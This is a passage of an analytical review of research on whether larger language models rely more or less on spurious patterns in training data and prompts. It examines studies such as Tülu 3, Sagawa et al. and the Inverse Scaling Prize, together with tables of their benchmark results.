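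The nonsense question about Paris is also less typical than it looks. When Shaib and colleagues put random words into the trained sequence of parts of speech, the instruct models gave the trained answer only 24%, 22% and 13% of the time, from smallest to largest. The models evidently needed some of the original words as well as the grammar. Accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above when key words were replaced with their opposites, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that form can override meaning. But one of their reversed sentences contains "lack a superficial detachment", which means roughly the same as having an association, so the trained answer may still fit that sentence.

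### Sentence forms in existing datasets

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FlanV2, a collection of older datasets rewritten as instructions with a fixed set of sentence templates for each task. They combined each input with every template, and counted a template as belonging to the input's own area if the model answered correctly and as foreign if it failed. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms and compared the scores.

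On Sentiment140, a task about the mood of tweets, OLMo 2 7B had an accuracy of 0.85 in the own-area group and 0.48 in the foreign group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both groups.

These results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Sorting templates by whether a model succeeded on them would produce a drop in any model sensitive to wording, because synonyms of a successful template usually do better than synonyms of a failed one. Some groups also look very small, since Llama 4 Maverick's four own-area scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also tested no reasoning models.

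GPT-4o had a smaller drop with synonyms than GPT-4o-mini on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which involves summarising news articles, its drop was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Patterns in Tülu 3's training data

The Tülu 3 comparison by Murray and colleagues covers a much wider range of model sizes, since the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its patterns also come from data that developers assembled for a working assistant, so they are more like the accidental patterns in a crowdsourced benchmark.

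One pattern is giving short answers in Malay. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, Tülu 3 gives the number and then lists the planets, but when asked in Malay it gives only the number. Another pattern links maths problems that include a character's backstory to a particular solution format.

Murray and colleagues conclude that scaling "does not massively impact the feature learning", although the smallest model was the most consistently overfit. The later stages of training did not remove the patterns either. After fine-tuning, the developers trained Tülu 3 on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these stages strengthened some patterns and weakened others.

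Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples, including 93% of those with numbered parts. When Murray and colleagues fine-tuned models on data without the phrase, the models never produced it, which shows that this harmless pattern came from the fine-tuning data and not pretraining. Changing the data also reduced a more harmful pattern, a tendency to reject true statements about who invented what.

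### Effects on benchmark scores

A stray closing phrase doesn't affect a benchmark score, but other patterns can. One unusual maths dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in Tülu 3's other maths datasets, and 65% of its answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers, it makes up the library's output.

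Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another maths dataset without changing their content. The model's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. The problem persisted after reinforcement learning on maths, where one might expect wrong answers to discourage it.

In their second experiment, Murray and colleagues used 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tasks for testing language models. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data includes exercises in extracting information from a text, which use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and ask for a one-word answer. The researchers put the BIG-Bench questions in the same style, but without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often just one word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The length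 and accuracy of responses from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B changed only slightly on the same questions.

The comparison with Qwen2 makes it unlikely that the new style simply made the questions harder. Qwen2 is an imperfect control, because the two models also differ in pretraining. Llama 3.1 without the Tülu 3 fine-tuning would have been better.

Familiar wording lowered the score in both experiments, whereas with instruction bias it raises the score. The effect depends on what the model learned to associate with the wording in training. Training examples containing "What is the name" give the model practice at the task Quoref tests, while those containing "Context:" teach it to answer briefly, which helps on one task and hurts on another. A learned pattern can therefore make a benchmark underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

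These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of size, however. Murray and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model as their main test case and do not report benchmark losses for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. Their evidence that patterns persist at larger sizes concerns the length and style of answers, not their accuracy.

### Commercial models

To look for similar failures in commercial models, Murray and colleagues built a search tool that writes prompts, has another model rate the responses, and concentrates on the kinds of prompt that produce bad ones. It found failures in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the search succeeded less often on larger models for one kind of failure but not for another. Of the final prompts it produced, 52% made Haiku, the smallest of the three models, contradict a user without good reason,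 compared with 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus, the largest. For answers with unnecessary computer code, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see a failure.

Haiku 4.5's mistakes in simple arithmetic clearly depend on how a question is worded. Murray and colleagues asked it to confirm that 2+5=7 using dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear rule that separated the wordings it got wrong from those it got right. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so the link to a pattern in that data is an inference from the Tülu 3 results. The prompts also lacked the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products, and adding them greatly reduced the failures that the search found.

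Later models still take shortcuts of another kind. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Among answers that matched the reference, the share reached by guessing, numerical search or another invalid method ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. Asked to find six consecutive primes with a given product, one model took the sixth root of the product and tried nearby primes instead of deriving the answer.

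Ren and colleagues found that such shortcuts became rarer with each new version of GPT and Gemini they compared, but that Claude Opus 4.8 took more of them than Opus 4.7. Successive versions differ in much more than size, so these results don't isolate its effect. The results also concern how the models solve problems, and don't show that they rely on question wording from their training data.

### Planted and selected patterns

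Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that size helps. Shaib and colleagues planted their patterns, with one sentence form covering 100% of each subject area, and Murray and colleagues searched for patterns that had visible effects. Such experiments can show that a large model still relies on some patterns, but not how many points those patterns add to its score on an ordinary benchmark, where most questions may not trigger any.

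In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cases in which a misleading feature causes a model to answer a question about an image incorrectly. For example, ski poles make a model describe a walking person as skiing. Models did far worse on these selected cases than on ordinary questions, and size had no consistent effect. The gap grew from 35 points for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters to 47 points with 90 billion, but shrank from 46 points for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion to 40 points with 32 billion.

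However, Yang and colleagues kept only the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911 ordinary questions. Human reviewers confirmed a misleading feature in 194 of them, less than 2% of the errors. The filtering probably missed some cases, but a 40-point gap on the selected items is compatible with a very small effect on the full benchmarks.

Studies that reword whole benchmarks avoid this kind of selection, and they find smaller effects. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a translation of the same text. Although the English and Spanish models were trained on the same facts, their scores differed by more than 2 points under standard multiple-choice scoring. The difference fell below 1 point when Janeiro and colleagues wrote several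 phrasings of each answer option and scored the option by the phrasing the model gave the highest probability. They also found that open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were sensitive to answer wording. The effect therefore persists in larger models, although it concerns the wording of answers, not questions.

Changes to the prompt can have larger effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) applied meaning-preserving changes to public benchmarks and reported that scores varied at all model scales. Janeiro and colleagues cite losses of up to 12% for frontier models in that study.

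Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of size on ordinary questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They used a language model to reword questions from four benchmarks, removed rewordings that changed the meaning or barely changed the text, and tested 13 models, including six sizes of Qwen 3. The table gives the Qwen 3 results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The majority column uses each model's most frequent result across all wordings of a question, and the last column counts the questions where the result changed with the wording.

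| Parameters | Original wording (%) | Average over wordings (%) | Change (points) | Majority result (%) | Inconsistent questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | −4.4 | 60.3 | 47.6 |
| 1.7B | 83.1 | 77.4 | −5.7 | 81.4 | 31.7 |
| 4B | 90.8 | 85.6 | −5.2 | 90.7 | 23.1 |
| 8B | 93.2 | 87.0 | −6.3 | 91.6 | 20.8 |
| 14B | 94.6 | 89.0 | −5.6 | 93.1 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | −5.4 | 92.4 | 16.5 |

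Every model scored about 4 to 6 points lower after rewording, and the largest model's score fell as much as the smaller models' scores. This fits the view that size doesn't remove the effect, but results on other benchmarks are less regular. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the four smallest models did slightly better with reworded questions and the two largest did worse.

Some of the GSM8K loss may come from faulty rewordings. Human checkers reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions for Faghih and colleagues and judged between 92% and 98% to be equivalent, depending on the benchmark. If 5% of the rewordings changed the question's meaning, a model that answered them all correctly would still lose about 5 points. The majority results, which a few bad rewordings would hardly affect, fell by no more than 2.3 points at any model size. However, a stricter check of the rewordings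 did not change the study's conclusions.

The share of questions with inconsistent results fell from 48% to 16% as model size increased. Some of this improvement arose because a model that gets nearly everything right has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model got only 6% of the questions wrong in their original wording, so for many questions it had answered correctly, it failed at least one rewording.

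## The case that larger models can rely on patterns more

A model with enough parameters can get every training question right, including the exceptions to a pattern. It can do this by learning the pattern and memorising each exception. The pattern still works on typical new questions, but the memorised exceptions don't help with new exceptions. A smaller model has no room to memorise, so it has to find a rule that covers both typical questions and exceptions, and it may handle new exceptions better as a result.

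*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this argument on two image datasets and simulated data. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data.

### Memorising the exceptions

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so gender is a misleading clue. Hair colour and gender divide the photographs into four groups, and blond men make up less than 1% of them all. In the second dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) usually matches the bird.

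Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group error, the error rate on the group a model handles worst. In training, they upweighted the rare groups by weighting each example in proportion to 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups had equal influence. They then increased model size by widening a neural network from width 1 to 96 for CelebA and by giving a simple classifier between 1 and 10,000 features for Waterbirds.

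| Data | Best small model, upweighted (%) | Large models, upweighted (%) | All sizes, ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
| Simulation | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

With upweighting, the larger models had a much higher worst-group error, even though their average error was lower. They made no mistakes on the rare groups in training, so they had memorised those examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

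The simulation shows what drives this. Each of its 3,000 training examples has a label, a spurious attribute, 100 core features that give noisy information about the label, and 100 spurious features that give noisy information about the attribute. Two quantities describe the data:

majority fraction = share of training examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label

spurious-core information ratio = noise variance of the core features / noise variance of the spurious features

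In the main simulation, the majority fraction is 0.9 and the ratio is 100/1 = 100. A high ratio means the spurious attribute is much easier to detect than the label.

A large model can memorise the examples its rule gets wrong, and by a rough count it has fewer to memorise if it uses the spurious features. If it averages the 100 core features, the remaining noise has a variance of 1, and it mislabels about 16% of the 3,000 examples, or about 480. The average of the spurious features has almost no noise, so a model that uses it mislabels only the 300 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that needs less memorising.

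A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and upweighting makes them count for half of the training loss. This gives the spurious rule a weighted error of 50%, compared with 16% for the core rule, so the small model learns the core rule. A large model already fits every example, so upweighting doesn't have this effect. Real models can mix both sets of features, so these counts are only a guide. But when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, increasing model size no longer did harm, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

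They also proved a version of the argument for a linear model with extra noise features that it can use for memorising. Of all the solutions that fit the training data, training picks the one with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. If n is the number of training examples, m the number of exceptions, s the variance of the noise features, and a, b and c are constants, then:

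some model that uses only the spurious feature has squared weight size ≤ a + b × m/s

every model that uses only the core feature has squared weight size ≥ c × n/s

When m is small enough relative to n, the spurious solution has smaller weights, and training is biased toward it. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model with no capacity to memorise can get less than a quarter wrong. The proof requires a majority fraction of at least 2000/2001, which is far more extreme than the 0.9 in the simulation.

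The effect of size depends on how common the exceptions are. With a majority fraction of 0.5, a model that used the spurious features would have to memorise 1,500 examples instead of 300. In that simulation the trend reversed, and large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Small models had an advantage only when the information ratio was 1 or more.

The same reversal occurred with the CelebA photographs. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data, and their average errors were almost equal (11.1% and 11.3%). Larger models did worse when exceptions were rare and better when exceptions were common, which makes this the clearest result in which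 size and frequency interact.

The majority fraction differs from pattern share, because a frequent phrase such as "What is the name" doesn't point to a particular answer. Applying the argument to Quoref would require a shortcut that does, such as choosing the most prominent name in the paragraph. The majority fraction would then be the share of training questions that this shortcut answers correctly.

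### Ordinary training

Fine-tuning on a benchmark normally gives every example equal weight. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their models this way, worst-group error was high at every size (last column of the table). The rough count suggests why. Without upweighting, the exceptions make up only 10% of the training loss, so the spurious rule has an error of 10%, compared with 16% for the core rule. Relying on the spurious features therefore reduces training error for small models as well as large ones.

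These results show that a larger model can improve its overall score without handling the exceptions well. The lowest average errors under ordinary training, 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, came from very large models whose worst-group error was still about 50%. The results do not show that larger models rely more on patterns under ordinary training.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training much more widely. They used three families of image model (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and the language model BERT, varied depth and width, and trained models with and without pretraining. Their data were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MNLI, in which words such as "never" in the second sentence of a pair are a misleading sign of contradiction.

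Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Among pretrained models, the error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MNLI and changed little on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18.4% lower than the 18-layer version. Among models without pretraining, the error did not change with size, which fits the explanation that larger models do better because of pretraining.

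Even so, most of the problem remained in larger models. Pham and colleagues compared their worst-group accuracy with published results for a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. Ordinary training reached 39.5% on Waterbirds and 67.5% on MNLI, while that method reached 84.6% and 77.7%. The rare groups were also very small, with only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images showing a waterbird on land.

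A later study found that size can do harm without any upweighting. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained image models and BERT models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. When they left an uneven mix of labels as it was, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew. The fall was most severe on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxic ones more often mention a group such as women or Muslims. (LaBonte and colleagues describe the CelebA result of Sagawa and colleagues as a case of ordinary training too, but it depended on upweighting.)

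Once the labels were balanced by a suitable method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, by up to 12 points in models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points in models that didn't. Balancing labels is a milder step than balancing groups because it equalizes the numbers of toxic and harmless comments regardless of whom they mention. The right method varied by dataset. Discarding data from the larger class worked well on CelebA but badly on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the few images of landbirds over water.

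The memorising argument applies only to models that can fit all their training data. No BERT model in the study fitted all of MNLI, and larger ones did much better on its worst group. On CivilComments, the larger BERT models did fit all the training data, and worst-group accuracy fell slightly beyond that point, even with balanced labels. Today's language models are thousands of times larger and could probably memorise a dataset the size of Quoref if developers trained them on it for long enough.

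Results from larger fine-tuned language models are mixed. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a study of text classification, planted shortcuts in training data and compared scores on test sets where the shortcut held and where it failed. Scores dropped less for Llama models than for BERT. Within Llama 2, however, the 13-billion-parameter model was less robust than the 7-billion-parameter one on Yelp reviews when the shortcut was a writing style. This is only one comparison, but it shows that a larger model isn't always more robust.

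### Patterns in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model infers the task from them without any change to its parameters. If all the examples with one answer share an irrelevant word, the model may infer that the word determines the answer. Larger models are usually better at learning from examples, so they might also learn a false rule more readily.

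Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this with two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a model family from Meta. In most of their tests, the models judged whether a review was positive or negative, and in one they judged whether a post was offensive. The prompt contained four solved examples. Tang and colleagues added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of the examples that had one particular answer. They then added the same trigger to test items with a different answer. A model that relied on the trigger would get these items wrong and score lower than it did without the trigger.

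They concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. For OPT, averaging their four datasets gives these figures:

| OPT parameters | Original accuracy (%) | Drop with word trigger (points) | Drop with sentence trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The evidence for a trend with model size is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With the word trigger, the drop is about the same at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and then doubles at 13 billion, so the trend depends on a single model. With the sentence trigger, the drop hardly changes with size, and OPT-13B still gets more items right than OPT-1.3B (57% against 55%).

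The two GPT-2 models differ far more. With the word trigger, the larger one lost an average of 33.7 points over three datasets, and the smaller one lost 1.0. But the smaller model's original accuracy was between 50% and 53%, which is close to guessing. Its small drop isn't a sign of robustness, because it had learned almost nothing from the examples and so could hardly have learned the shortcut.

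Tang and colleagues also report the trend for information extraction, where a model had to pick out a film's director or a departure date from a sentence and the trigger marked the wrong words. However, the OPT models showed the opposite trend, with OPT-13B losing less than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons. For film directors with a word trigger, for example, OPT-13B lost 6.6 points and OPT-1.3B lost 15.6.

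They found that very few examples were enough to teach the shortcut. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in four. Frequency seems to work differently in a prompt than in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, where the shortcut had to hold for a large majority of examples before increasing model size became harmful.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a pattern that already existed in the task. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 on HANS, the word-overlap test. The table shows the average of their reported accuracies on three kinds of sentence pair in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The few-shot prompts contained three random solved examples from MNLI, and the step-by-step prompts asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

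| Llama 2 parameters | No examples (%) | Few-shot (%) | No examples, step by step (%) | Few-shot, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.3 | 56.0 | 40.7 | 38.2 |
| 13B | 16.3 | 24.3 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| 70B | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |

The few-shot column is the strongest evidence that larger models can rely on a pattern more. The 70-billion-parameter model judged that the second sentence followed from the first in nearly every pair, whether or not it did. It scored 57.8% on a balanced sample of ordinary MNLI items, where a constant answer would score 33%, so it was not giving that answer to everything.

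The result doesn't hold for other prompts. Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models use shortcuts more when the prompt has no examples, but on those prompts the 70-billion-parameter model did best of the three and the 13-billion one worst. When the models reasoned step by step from examples, accuracy rose with size. The result doesn't hold for other models either. ChatGLM3, with only 6 billion parameters, got none of the few-shot pairs in the table right, while GPT-4 scored between 71% and 99% on them.

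*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), cites three studies in which greater model size did not reduce shortcut use and five in which it increased it, including those by Tang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues. Song, Li and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the examples in a prompt and so learn whatever those examples contain, including shortcuts. This would explain the results for the two GPT-2 models, but it fits the HANS results less well because the random MNLI examples contained no planted shortcut.

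This explanation also limits what the prompt studies can show about instruction bias. A model that learns a false rule from four examples may have no other evidence about what the user wants, whereas a model fine-tuned on Quoref sees thousands of examples, many of which do not follow the dominant pattern.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known collection of tasks on which larger models do worse came from a public contest. The contest, reported in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They measured scale by training compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. Three of the winning tasks involve patterns in the prompt.

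In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads ten examples of bets and judges whether taking each one was the right decision given the odds. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. In the final question, David wins a bad bet, which had a 94% chance of losing him 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning him 5 dollars. The right answer is still that he should not have played. Small models answered at random, but larger ones did worse than random, as if they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome.

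The Repetitive Algebra task gives the model nine equations with the same answer, such as 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a final equation whose answer is 39 again. Larger models in several families tended to copy the most recent answer. A smaller model that copied the most common answer would have been right without doing any algebra, so a score that falls with model size may mean only that larger models use a different shortcut. The trends varied between model families, and some families improved with scale.

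Pattern Match Suppression asks the model to continue a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A but end it unexpectedly, so the correct next letter is A. Every model McKenzie and colleagues tested did poorly. The smallest models in most families got a few right, perhaps because they were worse at recognising the alternation, while most of the larger ones continued the pattern every time.

Some of these trends later reversed. Google researchers tested PaLM, a model with up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks and found that performance on 7 of them began to rise again at the largest scale. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra, though its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed.

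McKenzie and colleagues explain the reversal by the order in which models acquire abilities. The smallest models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so they score near chance. Somewhat larger models can do only the easier task, so they are consistently wrong. The largest can do both, and they follow the instructions. In Hindsight Neglect, the easier task is to see who won the bet.

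The recovery was incomplete, since the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on three of the seven tasks. On one prize task, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in a text, performance improved at first as models got larger and then got worse. The contest asked for tasks on which larger models fail, so it can show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

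The models in these prompt studies are now several generations old, and neither the Tülu 3 comparison by Murray and colleagues nor the OLMo 2 experiments found that larger models generally rely more on patterns.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It examined 194 models that match pictures to written descriptions, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. It used CelebA and also UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object give misleading clues about the type of car. For comparison, it included ImageNet, a general test of image recognition.

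The table gives correlations between rankings of models, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column comes from 26 comparisons in which only the model's size varied. The CelebA and UrbanCars scores are accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

| Benchmark | Correlation of score with parameters | Correlation of score with amount of training data | Average change with larger size (points) |
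|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.63 |
| CelebA | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| UrbanCars | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.22 |

Larger models tend to do better on CelebA's worst group overall, but not when only size changes. Their advantage probably comes from other differences, such as more or better training data, much as RoBERTa's extra pretraining text helped it on HANS. On UrbanCars, larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.22 points. A few large losses must account for much of that average, so the result is better evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

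These models were not fine-tuned on either task, so any shortcuts they used came from pretraining. The quality of the pretraining data seems to matter a great deal. On UrbanCars, models trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, although the two averages also cover different models.

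One recent result supports the idea that larger language models follow their context more closely. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) examines how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps before it, including steps that researchers have altered. This dependence increased with model size and then levelled off, and models repaired an altered step at most 6% of the time. But following the steps is often sensible, because on problems with four or more steps, capable models scored no better than chance when they had to answer without the reasoning steps.

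A larger model can also do worse for reasons unrelated to patterns in the data. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On 115 questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. The larger models did better on 715 questions.

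Hakim attributes the 115 reversals to long-windedness. On these questions, larger models wrote longer responses, and the extra text often led to a mistake. To test this, Hakim asked three small and four large models to answer the same questions briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 81.3%. If the large models had learned a false rule from the wording of the questions, asking for shorter answers would not obviously have helped.

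The experiment has several weaknesses. Hakim selected the 115 questions because small models did better on them, and chance alone would produce some such questions even if size made no difference. The 28.4-point average therefore exaggerates the effect. Hakim also chose the four large models partly because they tended to overexplain. Two of them, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's own threshold for a large model.

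The benefit of asking for brief answers also varied between benchmarks. Large models overtook small ones on GSM8K and on a set of science questions, but these results rest on only 13 and 11 questions. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension benchmark with 34 of the reversed questions, the gap barely changed, going from 23.5 points to 24.3.

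## How pattern frequency in the training data changes the gap

Parmar and colleagues also wrote that a higher frequency of the dominant pattern in the training set "often increases" the gap between pattern and non-pattern questions. If so, dataset creators could reduce overestimation by collecting fewer questions of the dominant form, and a high share of such questions would itself be a warning sign.

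The experiment behind this claim appears only in the first version of their preprint, although the introductions to the second and third versions still state the result.

### Adding pattern examples in steps

For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues kept all the non-pattern training examples and added 0, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the pattern examples. They fine-tuned models on each of the five mixtures and compared the gaps.

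For base-size models, the gap widened on DROP (by over 20 points), PIQA (by about 5), Quoref and ClariQ as the pattern became more frequent in the training data. MultiRC and ROPES showed no clear trend. For large models, the changes were marginal.

With all the pattern examples in the training set, the preprint's scores were 1.4 points lower on pattern questions than on other questions for DROP, and 1.2 points higher for PIQA. Subtracting the reported increases implies that, without any pattern examples, scores on pattern questions were more than 21 points lower for DROP and about 4 points lower for PIQA. "Widened" is therefore misleading for DROP, where adding pattern examples such as "How many yards" questions nearly removed the difference. This calculation assumes that the reported increases run from the 0% mixture to the 100% one.

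A benchmark score is too high only if the model does better on pattern questions than on the rest after normal training, and on DROP it doesn't. Collecting fewer "How many" questions for DROP would probably have widened the difference between its scores on the two groups. On Quoref, by contrast, the gap with full training was 14.1 points in the preprint, so any increase moved it further from zero.

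Even on Quoref, a wider gap could mean that the model got better at "What is the name" questions or that it got worse at the others. The first seems more likely, because all five mixtures contain the same 8,347 non-pattern questions. The model's score on non-pattern questions would fall only if the added pattern questions interfered with what it learned from the others.

### Shares and training-set sizes

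The percentages in this experiment are not pattern shares. If P is the number of pattern examples available, N the number of non-pattern examples and k the fraction of P that goes into the training set, then:

pattern share = k × P / (k × P + N)

DROP has 48,422 pattern examples and 28,987 others. Adding 20% of the pattern examples (9,684) to the others makes them 9,684 / 38,671, or 25%, of the combined set. The table shows this share for the six datasets, calculated from Parmar and colleagues' counts.

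| Dataset | Share with 0% added (%) | 20% added | 50% added | 75% added | 100% added | Training examples, smallest to largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 0 | 53 | 74 | 81 | 85 | 1,280 to 8,566 |
| DROP | 0 | 25 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 28,987 to 77,409 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 11 | 24 | 32 | 38 | 3,159 to 5,131 |
| PIQA | 0 | 13 | 28 | 37 | 44 | 9,663 to 17,171 |
| Quoref | 0 | 21 | 40 | 50 | 57 | 8,347 to 19,399 |
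| ROPES | 0 | 36 | 59 | 68 | 74 | 366 to 1,412 |

The same step changes the share of pattern examples in the training data by very different amounts across datasets. In ClariQ, the first step raises the share from zero to more than half, while the last changes it by only 4 points. In MultiRC, the share never exceeds 38%, so the lack of a trend may only reflect the narrow range. The ROPES test set has 42 pattern questions, too few to reveal a moderate trend.

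A bigger problem is that removing the pattern examples leaves much less training data. The last column shows that ClariQ's training set shrinks from 8,566 items to 1,280, and that of ROPES falls to 366. A model may then do badly on pattern questions because its training set had no pattern examples or because it had too few examples of any kind. Training on random samples of the same sizes would have distinguished between these explanations.

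### Pattern-only and full training compared

The comparison between pattern-only and full training varies the number of non-pattern examples, from none to all of them, while keeping the number of pattern examples fixed.

The table shows how many points each score changed when the non-pattern examples were added. The DROP figures are for NumNet+, the arithmetic model.

| Dataset | Non-pattern examples added | T5-base, pattern score | T5-base, non-pattern score | BART-base, pattern score | BART-base, non-pattern score |
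|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 1,280 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 28,987 | +0.3 | +47.1 | | |
| MultiRC | 3,159 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +0.6 | +14.7 |
| PIQA | 9,663 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +0.4 | +5.2 |
| Quoref | 8,347 | +0.8 | +7.1 | +1.7 | +15.4 |
| ROPES | 366 | +2.9 | +6.7 | +0.1 | +11.0 |
| SciQA | 1,914 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +4.5 |

On Quoref, T5-base's gap narrows from 19.9 points to 13.6, almost entirely because the model improves on non-pattern questions. On DROP, the score on non-pattern questions rises from 31.8 to 78.9, while the score on pattern questions stays at about 76.

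Scores on pattern questions stayed flat, so the larger training set did not make the models better at everything. Reducing the pattern share, from 100% to 57% on Quoref, did not lower these scores either.

Together with the first experiment, this suggests that a lack of other question forms matters more than an abundance of the dominant one. T5-base was trained on the same 11,052 "What is the name" questions in both conditions, but it was much weaker on other questions when trained only on the dominant form. This would be a reason for dataset creators to collect more varied questions before discarding repetitive ones.

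DROP makes the effect look larger than it usually is. Its pattern questions all ask for a quantity, and NumNet+ has separate output components for numerical answers. A model trained only on "How many" questions may never have learned to answer with a name or a phrase, so part of the 47-point gain probably comes from learning to give a new type of answer as well as handle new wording. Across the other six datasets, the average gain on non-pattern questions is 4.0 points for T5-base and 8.4 for BART-base, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 on pattern questions.

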